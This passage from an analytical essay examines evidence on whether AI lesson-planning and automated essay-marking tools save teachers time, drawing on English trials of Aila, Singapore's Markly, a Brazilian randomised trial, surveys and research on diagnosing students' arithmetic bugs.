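The second trial tested Aila, a free tool from Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of teaching materials. A teacher picks a year group, subject and topic, and Aila proposes a learning objective and activities, which the teacher then refines. The trial ran for ten weeks in autumn 2025 with teachers of children aged 7 to 11. The Education Endowment Foundation published the results in October 2026 and reported that 464 teachers in 108 schools took part. Its project page, *Does using Aila,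 an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend…*, lists 86 schools, probably because that was the planned number. The recruitment notice, *New trial will find out if Oak's AI-powered lesson planning tool can…*, had given a target of around 450 teachers from 86 schools.

Teachers in the Aila group reported about 2.5 hours of preparation a week, against 3.3 hours in the comparison group, which is 49 minutes, or about a quarter, less. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's resources to be no worse. But the group used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, and nearly a fifth of its teachers never used it.

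A tool used for 7% of lessons seems unlikely to have cut total preparation time by a quarter. Even if Aila had eliminated the work on those lessons, they would need to have taken up a quarter of all preparation time beforehand, about three and a half times their share of lessons. If Aila had halved the work, they would need to have taken up half of all preparation time.

The whole saving could have come from the 7% of lessons, because preparation time is very uneven. A primary teacher who prepares 25 lessons in 3.3 hours spends an average of 8 minutes on each, presumably because most of them reuse existing material. A lesson that takes seven times the average would need 56 minutes, which is plausible for an unfamiliar topic planned from scratch. In *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, a podcast episode with Oak's interim chief executive, Hills and Henkel (2026) attribute the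 whole saving to these lessons and take it as evidence that Aila is useful for planning from scratch. But the headline result compares weekly totals between two groups of teachers, so it can't show by itself which lessons the saving came from.

The diaries may also have exaggerated the saving. Teachers knew which group they were in and reported their own hours, in a weekly form that NFER says took them five minutes at most. A saving of 49 minutes over 25 lessons is about two minutes per lesson, which few people could recall accurately at the end of a week. If teachers with a tool meant to save time rounded their hours down, or teachers without it rounded theirs up, part of the reported saving would not be real. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't prevent them from filling in the diary differently.

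The trial's rules may also have affected the result. The evaluators asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website. Teachers in the Aila group could still get new lessons from Aila, but the comparison group lost a source of ready-made lessons and got no replacement from Oak, which would make Aila look better. However, the comparison group could use other AI tools, which would make Aila look worse.

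Teachers who used Aila more also saved more time, even when the evaluators left out the first week and the half-term break. This pattern is consistent with a real effect, but the teachers decided how often to use Aila, and those who used it most may have differed from the others in ways that also affect planning time.

The time saved in the ChatGPT trial also seems large for how much teachers used the tool, though the mismatch is smaller. Teachers typically used ChatGPT for about a third of their lessons and saved 31% of their preparation time. If those lessons would otherwise have taken an average amount of preparation, ChatGPT would have had to cut it by more than 90%.

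The Education Endowment Foundation gave both results its "high" security rating, and their similarity strengthens the evidence. But both trials relied on diaries from teachers who knew which group they were in, so the results could share the same error. Some saving is likely, though its size is much less certain. It may also shrink over time, since use of the tool declined during both trials. NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila* limited its trial to teachers who planned at least some lessons from scratch, so teachers who never do would probably save less than 49 minutes.

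Even with these doubts, the trial is far better evidence than what came before it. At Aila's launch in 2024, Oak cited research in which about 60 teachers saved around three and a half hours a week, as Booth reported in *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant*. That saving is larger than the total preparation time of the trial's comparison group.

None of this gives a percentage that a school could apply to marking. A teacher checks a lesson plan once, uses it with a whole class and can use it again next year, but has to check the comments on each student's essay separately. A teacher will also find many of the faults in a plan while teaching from it, whereas a wrong comment may go home with the student unnoticed. The next trial in England won't give a figure for marking either, because it will again use weekly diaries to measure planning. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided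 use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend…* describes the study, which will run in colleges from February to May 2027.

### Markly and marking in Singapore

Singapore would be a good place to measure how much marking time automated feedback saves, because its education ministry has built its own marking tool. The tool, Markly, comments on the content and language of essays. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) reports that geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can already use it, and that some secondary schools are piloting it for English, history and social studies. The ministry is still collecting feedback from the pilot, and the only evidence so far on time saved is one teacher's estimate.

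Ghazali Abdul Wahab, an English teacher in the pilot, first marked three to five scripts in detail so that Markly could learn his style. His students then wrote a social media post and revised it repeatedly, and were on their sixth draft when Tushara visited. He said that marking six rounds by hand would take "practically a whole term", and that the process takes three weeks with Markly.

These are calendar weeks, which include the time students spend rewriting, so they are a poor measure of his working hours. The comparison is also with six rounds by hand, a workload he said would have been immense. Two rounds by hand might be a fairer baseline. With the times from the worked example, two drafts from a class of 30 would take 300 minutes by hand, while six drafts with software would take 180 × 2.9 + 30 = 552 minutes. The students would get three times as many rounds of comments, and the teacher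 would work about four hours more.

Offering students six rounds of feedback may be very worthwhile, since they improve their writing by revising it and few teachers could offer that many rounds unaided. But this differs from the ministry's stated aim of letting teachers focus more on individual students' needs.

Teachers still have to check automated feedback, whatever the subject. They must review Markly's suggestions before students see any of them. According to Yap (2026), in *Chinese Language teachers in secondary schools to use AI for marking essays*, the ministry applies the same rule to the AI marking of Chinese essays that secondary schools could use from September 2026. Ghazali also grades the final version himself because he has chosen not to use Markly's grades.

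GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has published a teacher survey from a 2025 hackathon project. Teachers said that marking homework and exams took three to four hours per class, or five to seven minutes per student in a class of 36. They also reported marking an average of 417 assignments a week. The 6.4 hours of weekly marking in the OECD survey would leave 55 seconds for each. The two surveys covered different teachers, and the 417 may be too high, but if it is roughly right, most of the assignments must be short exercises. A tool that needs two minutes of checking per assignment would slow this marking down, while an answer checker could take over much of it.

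The same project found that the AI tools teachers already had didn't reduce their marking much, because the rubrics needed constant adjustment. In the worked example, set-up happens once and takes half an hour. A teacher who has to revise the rubric for every assignment spends that half hour again each time, and with a single class of 30 this uses up nearly half of the time the software saves. One science teacher in Stomp's *How do we know AI is making a difference for teachers in classrooms?* said that AI "takes more time than it cuts".

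Some teachers feel that AI in general has reduced their workload but not their hours. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) describes an English study in which half of teachers said that AI had reduced their workload, but only a third said that it had reduced their hours. One in ten said that it had given them more work.

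## Whether the saved time reaches individual students

Teachers can use the time they save on marking to set more assignments, do other work such as planning and paperwork, be at home, or help individual students. The argument for automated feedback relies on them using it to help individual students. The other uses also have value, since students learn from extra practice and teachers with more free evenings may stay in the job longer, but none of them by itself helps teachers learn what a particular student has misunderstood.

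The length of teachers' working week doesn't show how they used the time they saved, because they work as long as before whether they give a saved hour to a struggling student or spend it on paperwork. A randomised trial in Brazil comes closest to showing this, because the researchers asked students how often they talked to their teachers about their essays and asked teachers how they spent their week.

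### The trial in Espírito Santo

*Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2020) describes a 2019 trial in 178 public schools in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, with about 19,000 students in their last year of high school. The students were preparing for ENEM, the national exam that largely decides who gets into university in Brazil. About 5 million people took it that year. For the essay, students write an argument about a social problem and must end with a policy proposal. Graders award up to 200 points for each of five skills, for a maximum of 1,000. Private school students do much better than public school students on every part of the exam, and the gap is widest on the essay.

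The researchers randomly assigned the schools to three groups. In 55 schools, students wrote five practice essays on an online platform that used AWE alone. Another 55 schools used the same platform with human graders added, and 68 comparison schools carried on as usual. Schools in all three groups were on a list to receive laptops, so a difference in equipment shouldn't explain the results.

A student who submitted an essay on the platform immediately saw counts of features such as words, spelling mistakes and informal expressions, and the essay's place on a five-level bar. In the AWE-only schools, the program also gave the student a predicted score and a stored comment for each skill, chosen to match the score. In the schools with human graders, the program kept its score hidden, including from the grader. The grader, paid 3.50 reais (about 85 US cents) per essay, scored the work and wrote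 a general comment, and the student could read the result about three working days later. Teachers in both groups could look up each essay's marking, class averages and the most common grammar mistakes.

More than 95% of teachers used the platform for each of the five essays, and 75 to 80% of students handed each one in. About 70% of students who submitted the first essay came back to see the human graders' comments, but only half did so for the last.

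The trial used an older kind of AWE that counts features of the text, so it didn't test what an LLM would do. The schools with human graders are a useful comparison because someone other than the teacher read the essays for content, as teachers now hope an LLM will, and teachers didn't have to approve the comments before students saw them.

### More essays and more conversations

Essay scores rose by just under 0.095 SD in both groups of schools that used the platform. That is about 17 points out of 1,000, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The human graders made no detectable difference. Scores on narrative writing and in other subjects didn't change.

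The largest gains were in the policy proposal, at 0.16 SD with graders and 0.14 SD without. Gains in grammar and structure were less than half as large. Ferman and colleagues find this surprising, because software that counts features can't judge whether a proposal makes sense, and they suggest that teachers made up for what the program lacked. A simpler possibility is that the program's feedback helped students directly. The program counted the elements of a proposal, such as mentions of who should act, so a student who had left the proposal out could have learned this from the count without the teacher's help.

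Three weeks before the exam, about 14,000 students answered questions about their practice during the year. The table shows the average answers for the comparison schools. For the other schools, it shows those averages plus the platform's estimated effect.

| Per student in 2019 | Comparison schools | AWE with human graders | AWE alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice essays written | 4.89 | 6.24 | 6.41 |
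| Essays that received a grade | 3.72 | 5.36 | 5.44 |
| Graded essays discussed with the teacher | 2.32 | 3.08 | 3.22 |
| Discussed, as a share of essays written | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Discussed, as a share of essays graded | 62% | 57% | 59% |

Students who used the platform with graders wrote 28% more essays and discussed 33% more essays with their teachers. Without graders, the increases were 31% (rounded up to 32% in the paper's text) and 39%. The paper describes the increase in discussed essays as "roughly 35%". The share of essays that led to a conversation therefore barely changed.

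At least four-fifths of the extra conversations can be attributed to the extra essays. If teachers had kept discussing 47.4% of what students wrote, the additional essays would have produced 1.35 × 0.474 = 0.64 more discussions per student in the group with graders, and 1.52 × 0.474 = 0.72 more in the group with AWE alone. The actual increases were 0.76 and 0.90, and the difference came from teachers discussing a slightly larger share of the essays.

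An advocate could fairly reply that holding the share steady was an achievement. If teachers had still discussed only 2.32 essays per student, the share would have dropped to about 37%. Instead, they held a third more conversations, either by finding more time or by making each one shorter. The questionnaire doesn't show which, because it recorded how many essays students had discussed but not for how long, so ten minutes on the logic of an argument counts the same as a few words while handing back a page.

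The trial also had no group of schools where students wrote the extra essays and teachers marked them by hand. The platform came with a schedule of five essays on prepared topics, and that schedule alone might have led to more writing and more discussion of that writing.

There is also no sign that the extra attention went mainly to struggling students. Among the quarter of students with the lowest language scores at the start of the year, the platform raised essay scores by only 0.03 to 0.04 SD, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 SD in the other three quarters. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if freed time helped the weakest students most.

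### How the teachers spent their week

Ferman and colleagues interviewed the teachers by phone after the exam and asked how many hours they spent on each kind of task in a typical week. The trial's public registration, *Can Artificial Intelligence Improve Writing?* (Riva, Ferman and Lima, 2018), had listed teachers' use of time among the outcomes to measure.

| Hours per week | Comparison schools | Change with human graders | Change with AWE alone |
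|---|---|---|---|
| Marking essays | 6.05 | −0.47 | −0.27 |
| Correcting other homework | 3.82 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Preparing classes | 10.19 | −0.71 | +0.07 |
| Supporting individual students | 3.14 | −0.71 | −0.35 |
| Working outside school | 6.14 | −1.19 | −0.15 |

None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. Teachers in both groups actually reported giving less individual support than teachers in the comparison schools, but these estimates are very imprecise. With AWE alone, the true effect on individual support could be anything from a loss of an hour and a half per week to a gain of about fifty minutes.

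A rough calculation suggests that the extra conversations were too few for this survey to detect. The trial had about 60 students for every teacher, so 0.76 to 0.90 more discussions per student is around 50 more per teacher. If each took five minutes, that would be about four hours over the year, or ten minutes a week across the roughly 25 weeks in which students used the platform before they answered the questionnaire. Chance alone could move the survey's estimate for individual support by more than an hour.

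The saving in marking time was probably small too. Between 75 and 80% of students handed in each of the five essays, so an average student wrote about 3.9 essays on the platform. But students wrote only about 1.4 more essays in total, so around 2.4 of the platform essays must have replaced ones they would have written anyway. Judging by the comparison schools, teachers would have graded about three-quarters of the replaced essays. At five minutes each, this would have taken a little over nine hours per year for 60 students, or about 22 minutes per week. The survey's estimates of the saving were 16 and 28 minutes.

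If these calculations are roughly right, nearly half of the saved time went to conversations with students. That would support the advocates' case, but the calculations rely on guesses about how long marking and talking take, and assume that teachers didn't also read the work the platform had marked.

Only the change in work at home looks sizeable. Teachers with human graders reported working 1.19 fewer hours per week at home, about a fifth of the usual amount, while teachers with AWE alone reported almost no change. Ferman and colleagues call the fall marginally significant, but their p-value of about 0.12 comes from a one-sided test, which considers a change in only one direction. The estimate is 1.2 times its standard error, and an ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.23.

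Missing answers weaken the result further. About 12% of teachers in the comparison schools didn't take part in the phone survey, compared with nearly 20% of those with human graders. If the busiest teachers were the ones who didn't respond, the remaining teachers with human graders would seem to work less at home even if the platform had changed nothing. To see how much this could matter, the researchers removed teachers from the comparison group until the response rates matched, dropping either those with the longest hours or those with the shortest. The estimated effect ranged from 1.33 fewer hours to 1.03 more.

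Teachers with human graders also felt less rushed. Of these teachers, 9% said their time for teaching writing was "very insufficient", compared with 23% in the comparison schools and a similar share in schools with AWE alone. The missing answers cast doubt on this result too, but the pattern makes sense. The software handled only spelling and structure, so teachers still had to read for content, which is the slow part of the job, until graders took over some of it.

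Another reason for caution about the teachers' weekly hours is that they come from the same phone calls as their essay counts, many of which the researchers thought were implausible. Teachers in the comparison schools recalled setting an average of 16.5 practice essays during the year, while their students recalled writing 4.9. Some students surely skipped essays, and the questionnaire counted no more than ten per student, but the gap is still very large. The researchers relied on the students' numbers instead.

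### What the teachers knew about their students

Extra time with students helps with diagnosis only if the teacher learns something from it. The researchers asked teachers to rate from 1 to 10 how well they knew their students' strengths and weaknesses in writing. The average in the comparison schools was 8.2, and the platform changed the rating by 0.05 points or less. Teachers did not feel that they knew their students any better, even though they had a third more conversations and could see scores and common errors on screen. However, the high average left little room for improvement on this scale.

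The teachers also predicted their students' average score on the exam. Their predictions were off by about 86 points out of 1,000 in the comparison schools, and by about the same amount in the schools with human graders. With AWE alone, the error was 30 points smaller, which would be a real improvement, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Predicting a class average is also a much cruder skill than judging what each student can do, let alone explaining why a student makes an error.

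These results support the critics no more than the advocates. If teachers learn about their students mainly by marking, those who handed part of it to software should have known less about them by the end of the year, but neither measure shows a clear loss. Perhaps the extra conversations made up for what teachers no longer saw while marking. A single school year may also be too short for a loss to show, or the teachers may have kept reading the essays, all of which the platform let them see.

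### How the findings reached policymakers

Later accounts of the trial make stronger claims about teachers' time than its tables support. Two come from J-PAL (the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab), a research network that promotes randomised trials of social programmes. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil* says that teachers "shifted their work hours" from routine tasks, such as looking for spelling mistakes, towards nonroutine ones, such as helping individual students. A later summary goes further, crediting the tool with easing teachers' workloads and giving them more one-on-one time with students.

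The hours that teachers reported in the 2020 paper show no such shift. The trial found that students discussed more essays with their teachers, but this does not necessarily mean that teachers spent more time on these discussions. Conversations may have become shorter, or teachers may have held them in lessons they would have taught anyway.

The researchers' wording also became bolder in the revised version of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Teacher Tasks and Individualized Pedagogy*, where Ferman, Lima and Riva (2021) conclude that teachers' "task composition shifted toward nonroutine activities". The main figures hardly changed. J-PAL's summary of the revised version gives 29% and 32% more essays written, about 35% more discussed and a gain of about 0.09 SD. The conclusion is defensible if "composition" refers to what teachers did with each student, since the software took over some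 grading and conversations became more frequent, but it can't be read as a finding about hours.

Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the evaluation through J-PAL. The researchers declared no financial interest in the results and published the weak findings on teachers' time along with the strong ones on scores. The summaries leave out the findings on teachers' time.

In 2022, the state government of Espírito Santo extended the platform, made by the Brazilian company Letrus, to all public school students in their final year, according to J-PAL's *Artificial intelligence to strengthen high school students’ writing skills*. It chose the version without human graders because that version was cheaper, returned feedback faster and raised scores just as much. The choice is sensible if the goal is better essays, but the state might have hesitated if it had wanted to relieve teachers, because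 only teachers using the version with human graders had reported feeling less short of time.

Students also used the platform less once it was no longer part of a trial. On average, 50% submitted essays in 2022 and 60% in 2023, compared with 75 to 80% in 2019. The effects on essays and conversations may have shrunk as a result.

### Comments on ideas instead of commas

Teachers can also give a student individual attention through written comments. If software catches the spelling mistakes, the teacher's comments can deal with the argument. In *Automated essay evaluation software in English Language Arts classrooms*, Wilson and Czik (2016) tested this in eight American eighth-grade classes. Four classes received comments from both their teacher and PEG Writing, a descendant of the 1966 Project Essay Grade system. The other four received comments only from their teacher.

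The teachers didn't comment less when the software also gave feedback, and a larger proportion of their comments concerned higher-level skills, such as developing and organising ideas. Advocates hope for this change, and it didn't require anyone to find extra time for conversations. However, this summary of the findings comes from Measurement Incorporated, which makes PEG Writing. The study also covered only eight classes, with very few teachers, so the result could reflect the habits of one or two people.

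Around 2020, Link, Mehrzad and Rahimi compared two writing classes for second-language learners, one with AWE and one without, and found no such shift. The teacher whose students used the software did not comment significantly more on content and organisation. Because the study covered only two classes, it is no more decisive than the American result, and the two studies leave the question open.

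LLMs may change whether the saved time reaches individual students. PEG Writing had little to offer on a student's ideas, so that feedback was left to the teacher. An LLM drafts comments on ideas too, so the teacher's job becomes checking those comments instead of writing them. For example, the extra comments that students got through FeedbackWriter were based mostly on the program's assessment of the essay. Whether they count as more attention from the teacher depends on how closely the teaching assistant read the essay.

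### What teachers report in surveys

Surveys cover far more teachers than the trials do, and their questions are about current AI tools. But most of those questions are about how much time teachers save, and hardly any are about how they spend it.

The best-known estimate of the time saved comes from the polling company Gallup. Ash reports in *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* that American teachers who use AI at least once a week estimate that it saves them 5.9 hours per week. Over a school year of 37.4 weeks, that is about 220 hours, or the six weeks in the title. Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, a charity that funds education programmes, surveyed 2,232 public school teachers in March and April 2025, and 32% of them used AI weekly.

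Gallup did not ask teachers for a weekly total, but added up their estimates of the time they saved on separate tasks, such as making worksheets and grading. Teachers gave each estimate to the nearest half hour, and small errors accumulate when such estimates are added. A teacher who saved 20 minutes on each of six tasks, and rounded each up to half an hour, would report three hours instead of two. The estimates also have no comparison group and are far above the 25 and 49 minutes per week that teachers saved in the English trials of lesson planning.

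Ash reports that teachers put the time they save into more nuanced feedback, individualised lessons, emails to parents and getting home earlier. Some teachers therefore spend saved time on individual students. The evidence is qualitative, drawn from teachers' descriptions in their own words, so it doesn't show what proportion of teachers do this.

The British survey that Kenney describes asked directly about working hours. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,033 teachers in June 2026 for Bett, a trade show for educational technology. Among teachers who used AI, the answers were:

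| Effect of AI | Less | The same | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| Hours worked | 35% | 55% | 4% |

Among regular users who saved time, the most common estimate was one or two hours per week, well below Gallup's average even though AI tools had another year to improve. Only 7% estimated more than five hours.

The 55% who work the same hours include teachers who saved nothing, teachers who gave the saved time to their students, and teachers who lost it to paperwork. Kenney reports that most teachers felt other demands had taken up the hours they saved, and Duncan Verry, a director at Bett, said that "something else fills it". Neither breaks down those demands, though whether they involved students or paperwork matters a great deal to advocates of automated feedback.

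The result at least doesn't favour Bett, which paid for the research. Bett's exhibitors sell educational technology and would presumably have preferred a finding that the technology shortens the working week.

Above all, the survey has little to do with marking. Only 8% of the teachers who used AI marked or graded with it, while 76% used it to prepare lesson resources. Since about eight in ten of those surveyed used AI, that 8% is fewer than 70 people. The figures for workload and hours are mostly about worksheets and lesson plans, and saving an hour on those doesn't reduce a teacher's contact with students' work.

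### Working hours in Danish records

Teachers' memories are a weak basis for measuring hours, so independent records help. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teaching, in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to employment records and compared how earnings and hours changed for workers who did and didn't adopt AI chatbots.

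Users reported average time savings of about 3%, or an hour and a quarter in a 41-hour week. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant change in recorded hours or earnings in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a revised version of the study, rules out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. If the reported savings are real, most of the saved time apparently went into other work.

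Recorded hours reflect actual work time better in some jobs than in others. A salaried teacher who stops marking at nine in the evening instead of ten may have the same recorded hours, so the Danish data could miss the kind of relief that teachers with human graders reported in Brazil. The data also cover chatbots in general, during their first two years, and don't measure how teachers divide the day between students and paperwork.

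New tasks may take up some of the saved time. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers reorganised work around AI and created tasks such as overseeing what it produces. According to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*, 8.4% of workers had acquired new tasks of this kind, including teachers who watched for students cheating with AI. By June 2026 this was a common worry in British schools, where 57% of the secondary teachers in the Bett survey suspected that at least one pupil had handed in AI-assisted work without permission in the previous four weeks. Teachers who investigate such cases spend time on individual students, but not in the way that advocates of automated feedback intended.

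## What it takes to diagnose a student's difficulty

A teacher who gains ten minutes with a student still has to work out what the student is doing wrong. The clearest examples come from arithmetic, because the digits of an answer give evidence of the faulty method that produced it.

### Three subtractions

A student answers 52 − 38 = 26, 71 − 46 = 35 and 68 − 25 = 43. Only the last answer is right, so the mark is one out of three. But a teacher who looks at each column may notice that the student always takes the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. In 52 − 38, the student took 2 from 8 and 3 from 5. The same method gives the right answer to 68 − 25 because the larger digit is on top in both columns.

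Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, set out to explain why students make such mistakes, not just identify them. They called a precise fault in a student's method a "bug", as in a computer program. A year earlier, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) had described how software could search for bugs. The software broke subtraction into small steps, such as borrowing from the next column, and stored faulty versions of these steps beside the correct ones. It then solved the student's problems using different faulty versions until its answers matched the student's.

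Different mistakes can produce the same wrong answer, so a teacher needs to compare at least two explanations. This student might instead be borrowing ten for the units column and forgetting to take one from the tens.

| Question | Correct answer | Takes smaller digit from larger | Borrows but forgets to reduce the tens | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 | 24 | 26 |
| 71 − 46 | 25 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
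| 68 − 25 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 83 − 27 | 56 | 64 | 66 | not yet asked |

The first answer suggests reversed columns, though a student who forgot to reduce the tens and also got 12 − 8 wrong could arrive at 26. Either bug could produce the second answer. If the top digit is *t* and the bottom digit is *b*, reversing the column gives *b* − *t* and borrowing gives 10 + *t* − *b*, which are equal when *b* is 5 more than *t*.

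A good next question is 83 − 27, because the two bugs and the correct method all give different answers. With 94 − 49, both bugs give 55, so the teacher couldn't tell them apart. The teacher should also ask the student to explain the method aloud, in case it is one the teacher hasn't thought of.

Even four answers are weak evidence for a diagnosis. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, accepted a bug only if it reproduced all of a student's answers on a test, which helped them separate bugs from slips, which are unintended errors. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI teaching systems, includes the same bug with eight subtractions. To pass, a system has to state the exact rule the student is following, since "borrowing problem" is too vague, use the correct answers as evidence for that rule, and reject the tempting explanation that the student only struggles with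 zeros.

More of the same practice would mostly let the student rehearse the wrong rule. The lesson has to address the step that fails, for example by using bundles of ten sticks. The student lays out 52 as five bundles and two loose sticks, and finds that taking away eight loose sticks requires opening a bundle. There are now four bundles and twelve loose sticks, and taking away 38 leaves 14. The student then adds 38 to the old answer, 26, and sees that it was wrong because the total is 64 instead of 52. A student with the other bug already knows how to open a bundle and only needs to record that there is one fewer.

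Brown and colleagues show what happens when a teacher attributes a student's mistake to the wrong bug. Max subtracts 284 from 437 and gets 253. The teacher tells him that he forgot to reduce the 4 in the hundreds column after borrowing. But Max takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column and has never borrowed, so the explanation means nothing to him and he decides he must be stupid. The teacher sees no improvement and comes to believe the same. Both bugs produce 253, because 13 − 8 and 8 − 3 both equal 5, so the teacher couldn't have identified Max's bug from this answer alone.

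### What the teacher needs

A diagnosis like this one, and the lesson that follows from it, require four things:

- evidence of how the student thinks, such as the full answers or the student's own account of the method
- knowledge of common misconceptions, so that 26 suggests a reversed column and not just carelessness
- time to ask another question and listen to the reply
- another way to teach the point, since the first explanation didn't work

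Automated feedback is meant to give teachers more time. It may also give them more or less evidence about a student's difficulty, depending on what they get to see, but it does not by itself improve their knowledge or methods.

Knowledge of misconceptions can improve quickly with practice. Brown and colleagues had 24 student teachers play a game called BUGGY in pairs for about an hour and a half. The computer played a pupil who made a consistent error, and the players set it problems until they thought they had found the error. They then had to predict the pupil's answers to five new problems. On written tests, the student teachers correctly described 55 of 168 error patterns (33%) before the game and 75 (45%) afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice.

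The game also exposed the common diagnostic mistake of asking only questions that fit the first guess. One player saw a pupil answer 199 for 19 + 9, then set two more problems with a single digit at the bottom. The player concluded that the pupil wrote the bottom number after the top one, and predicted 812 for 8 + 12. The pupil answered 128, because the bug was to attach the single digit to the end of the other number, whether that digit was on the top or the bottom. One problem with the single digit on top would have revealed the player's error.

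### How accurately teachers judge students

Researchers have measured diagnosis far less often than judgement accuracy, which is how closely teachers' estimates of what students can do match the students' measured performance. They usually report accuracy as a correlation, where 1 means the teacher's estimates line up perfectly with test scores and 0 means the two are unrelated. In 2012 Südkamp and colleagues pooled 75 studies and found a mean correlation of 0.63 and a median of 0.53. Teachers judged more accurately when they knew which test their judgement would be compared with, and when the question was specific.

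*Teachers' judgment accuracy* (Kaufmann, 2024) combined those studies with older and newer ones, for a total of 122 studies and nearly 86,000 students. The average correlation between teachers' ratings and students' test scores was 0.58, or 0.65 after correcting both for measurement error. Accuracy was about the same in mathematics and language. If scores and ratings follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.58 means that a teacher would put two randomly chosen students in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Teachers are less accurate about abilities further from schoolwork. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (2016) found an average correlation of 0.43 for qualities such as intelligence and creativity.

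So teachers know a fair amount about who is doing well, but the figures are little evidence of whether they know why. A teacher who predicted that the student with the three subtractions would get one right could be exactly right without knowing about the reversed columns. Correlations also ignore the overall level, so a teacher who overestimated every student by 20 points could still have a correlation of 1. The Brazilian trial, which found no clear change in teachers' knowledge of their students, used similarly coarse measures.

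### What teachers do with test results

After 2001, many American school districts bought or wrote "interim" tests, which students take every few weeks so that teachers can adjust their lessons. In *Can Interim Assessments Be Used for Instructional Change*, Goertz, Olah and Riggan (2009) studied how 45 elementary teachers in nine schools, in Philadelphia and a suburban district, used their students' mathematics results.

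The teachers used the results to decide which topics to teach again and to which students. But fewer than half changed how they taught in response to any kind of formative assessment, and many of those who did just tried "a different way" or used more physical objects, hoping something would work. In Philadelphia, reteaching often meant going through problems from the test again. The teachers said the tests mostly confirmed what they already knew.

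The tests were part of the trouble. On a good multiple-choice question, each wrong option matches a particular error. A student who chooses 26 for 52 − 38, for example, reveals the error of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Goertz and colleagues examined two Philadelphia tests of 20 questions each and found that only five or six questions on each had wrong options reflecting several typical errors. Only two or three had options that revealed a mathematical misunderstanding rather than, say, a misreading of the question.

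The teachers also interpreted the same errors differently. When shown a student who had incorrectly added fractions with different denominators, some said the student hadn't found a common denominator, while others said the student didn't understand that a denominator gives the number of parts in the whole. The first explanation leads to repeating the steps, and the second to teaching what a fraction is. Teachers who looked for conceptual understanding were much more likely to change their methods, perhaps because they also knew more ways to teach the topic.

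A 2011 study of middle-school mathematics teachers by Shepard, Davidson and Bowman came to much the same conclusion. Interim test data generally gave the teachers no idea what to do next except reteach, according to *Publications & Resources*, the catalogue of CRESST, a Los Angeles research centre on testing. Many of the teachers had very little training in using the results.

This matters for students' results too. *Does Studying Student Data Really Raise Test Scores?* (Hill, 2020) reviewed evaluations of ten programmes in which teachers studied test data. Of 23 student outcomes, two improved, one got worse and 20 showed no significant change. With that many outcomes, about one would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. Yet in a 2016 survey, 94% of American middle-school mathematics teachers said they had analysed students' test results in the previous year, and 15% had spent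 more than 40 hours on it.

Counting significant results can miss small benefits. The Hechinger Report's *Researchers blast data analysis for teachers to help students* describes a second review, by Susan Brookhart and Charles DePascale. It found weak gains in mathematics but none in reading in two randomised experiments, and no significant effect in two other comparisons. The gains from studying test data are probably small, if any. But interim tests are a crude source of evidence, and a teacher who studied students' full answers might learn more.

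### Whether time is what teachers lack

Teachers seem to need more than time to change their teaching. The two districts in the study by Goertz and colleagues provided time. In Philadelphia, every sixth week was for review and reteaching, and the suburban district usually allowed three to five days between a practice test and the final one. Both districts also provided software for looking at the results and staff to help teachers. Most teachers still taught the material the same way as before.

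The tests contained little evidence of what students misunderstood, though, so the teachers may have lacked evidence rather than methods. A week with a whole class is also different from ten minutes with one student, and individual help during lessons was rare in Philadelphia, partly because most teachers had no other adult in the room. The study also had no comparison group without the extra time, so it can't show how much the time helped.

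Hill mentions two programmes that did raise achievement, and both combined test data with other support. One in the United States trained teachers in mathematics and in how students think about it. One in the Netherlands gave teachers and students advice based on the results and set students personalised exercises online. This fits the idea that teachers need knowledge and methods as well as time. But it isn't clear which parts of either programme worked, and the Dutch exercises could have helped students even if their teachers had changed nothing.

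More time alone is therefore unlikely to improve diagnosis much, but teachers may still have too little of it. Based on the OECD's international average for marking time, software could free only about two minutes a week per student for a teacher with a hundred students. That is enough time to ask a student to solve 83 − 27 and explain how they did it, if the teacher knows to ask this question, but not enough to use the bundles of sticks as well.

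### What teachers learn from marking

Critics of automated feedback argue that it saves teachers time but deprives them of evidence about their students. Doyle, Nash and colleagues (2025), in *'They want You to Read Their Work'*, heard this from several of the 12 teachers they interviewed in England. One said, "I don't think I'd get to know my students and their quirks as effectively." Another thought that students would put less effort into their writing if they knew the teacher wouldn't read it. A few of the nine students in the study's focus groups made similar points, and one said it would be demotivating if nobody would ever check the work.

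Other teachers saw it differently. One expected software to do the assessing and leave more time for working out each student's next step. Another taught more than 120 11- and 12-year-olds across four classes and had no time to go through each test question by question, so marking by hand wasn't giving this teacher the evidence that critics fear losing.

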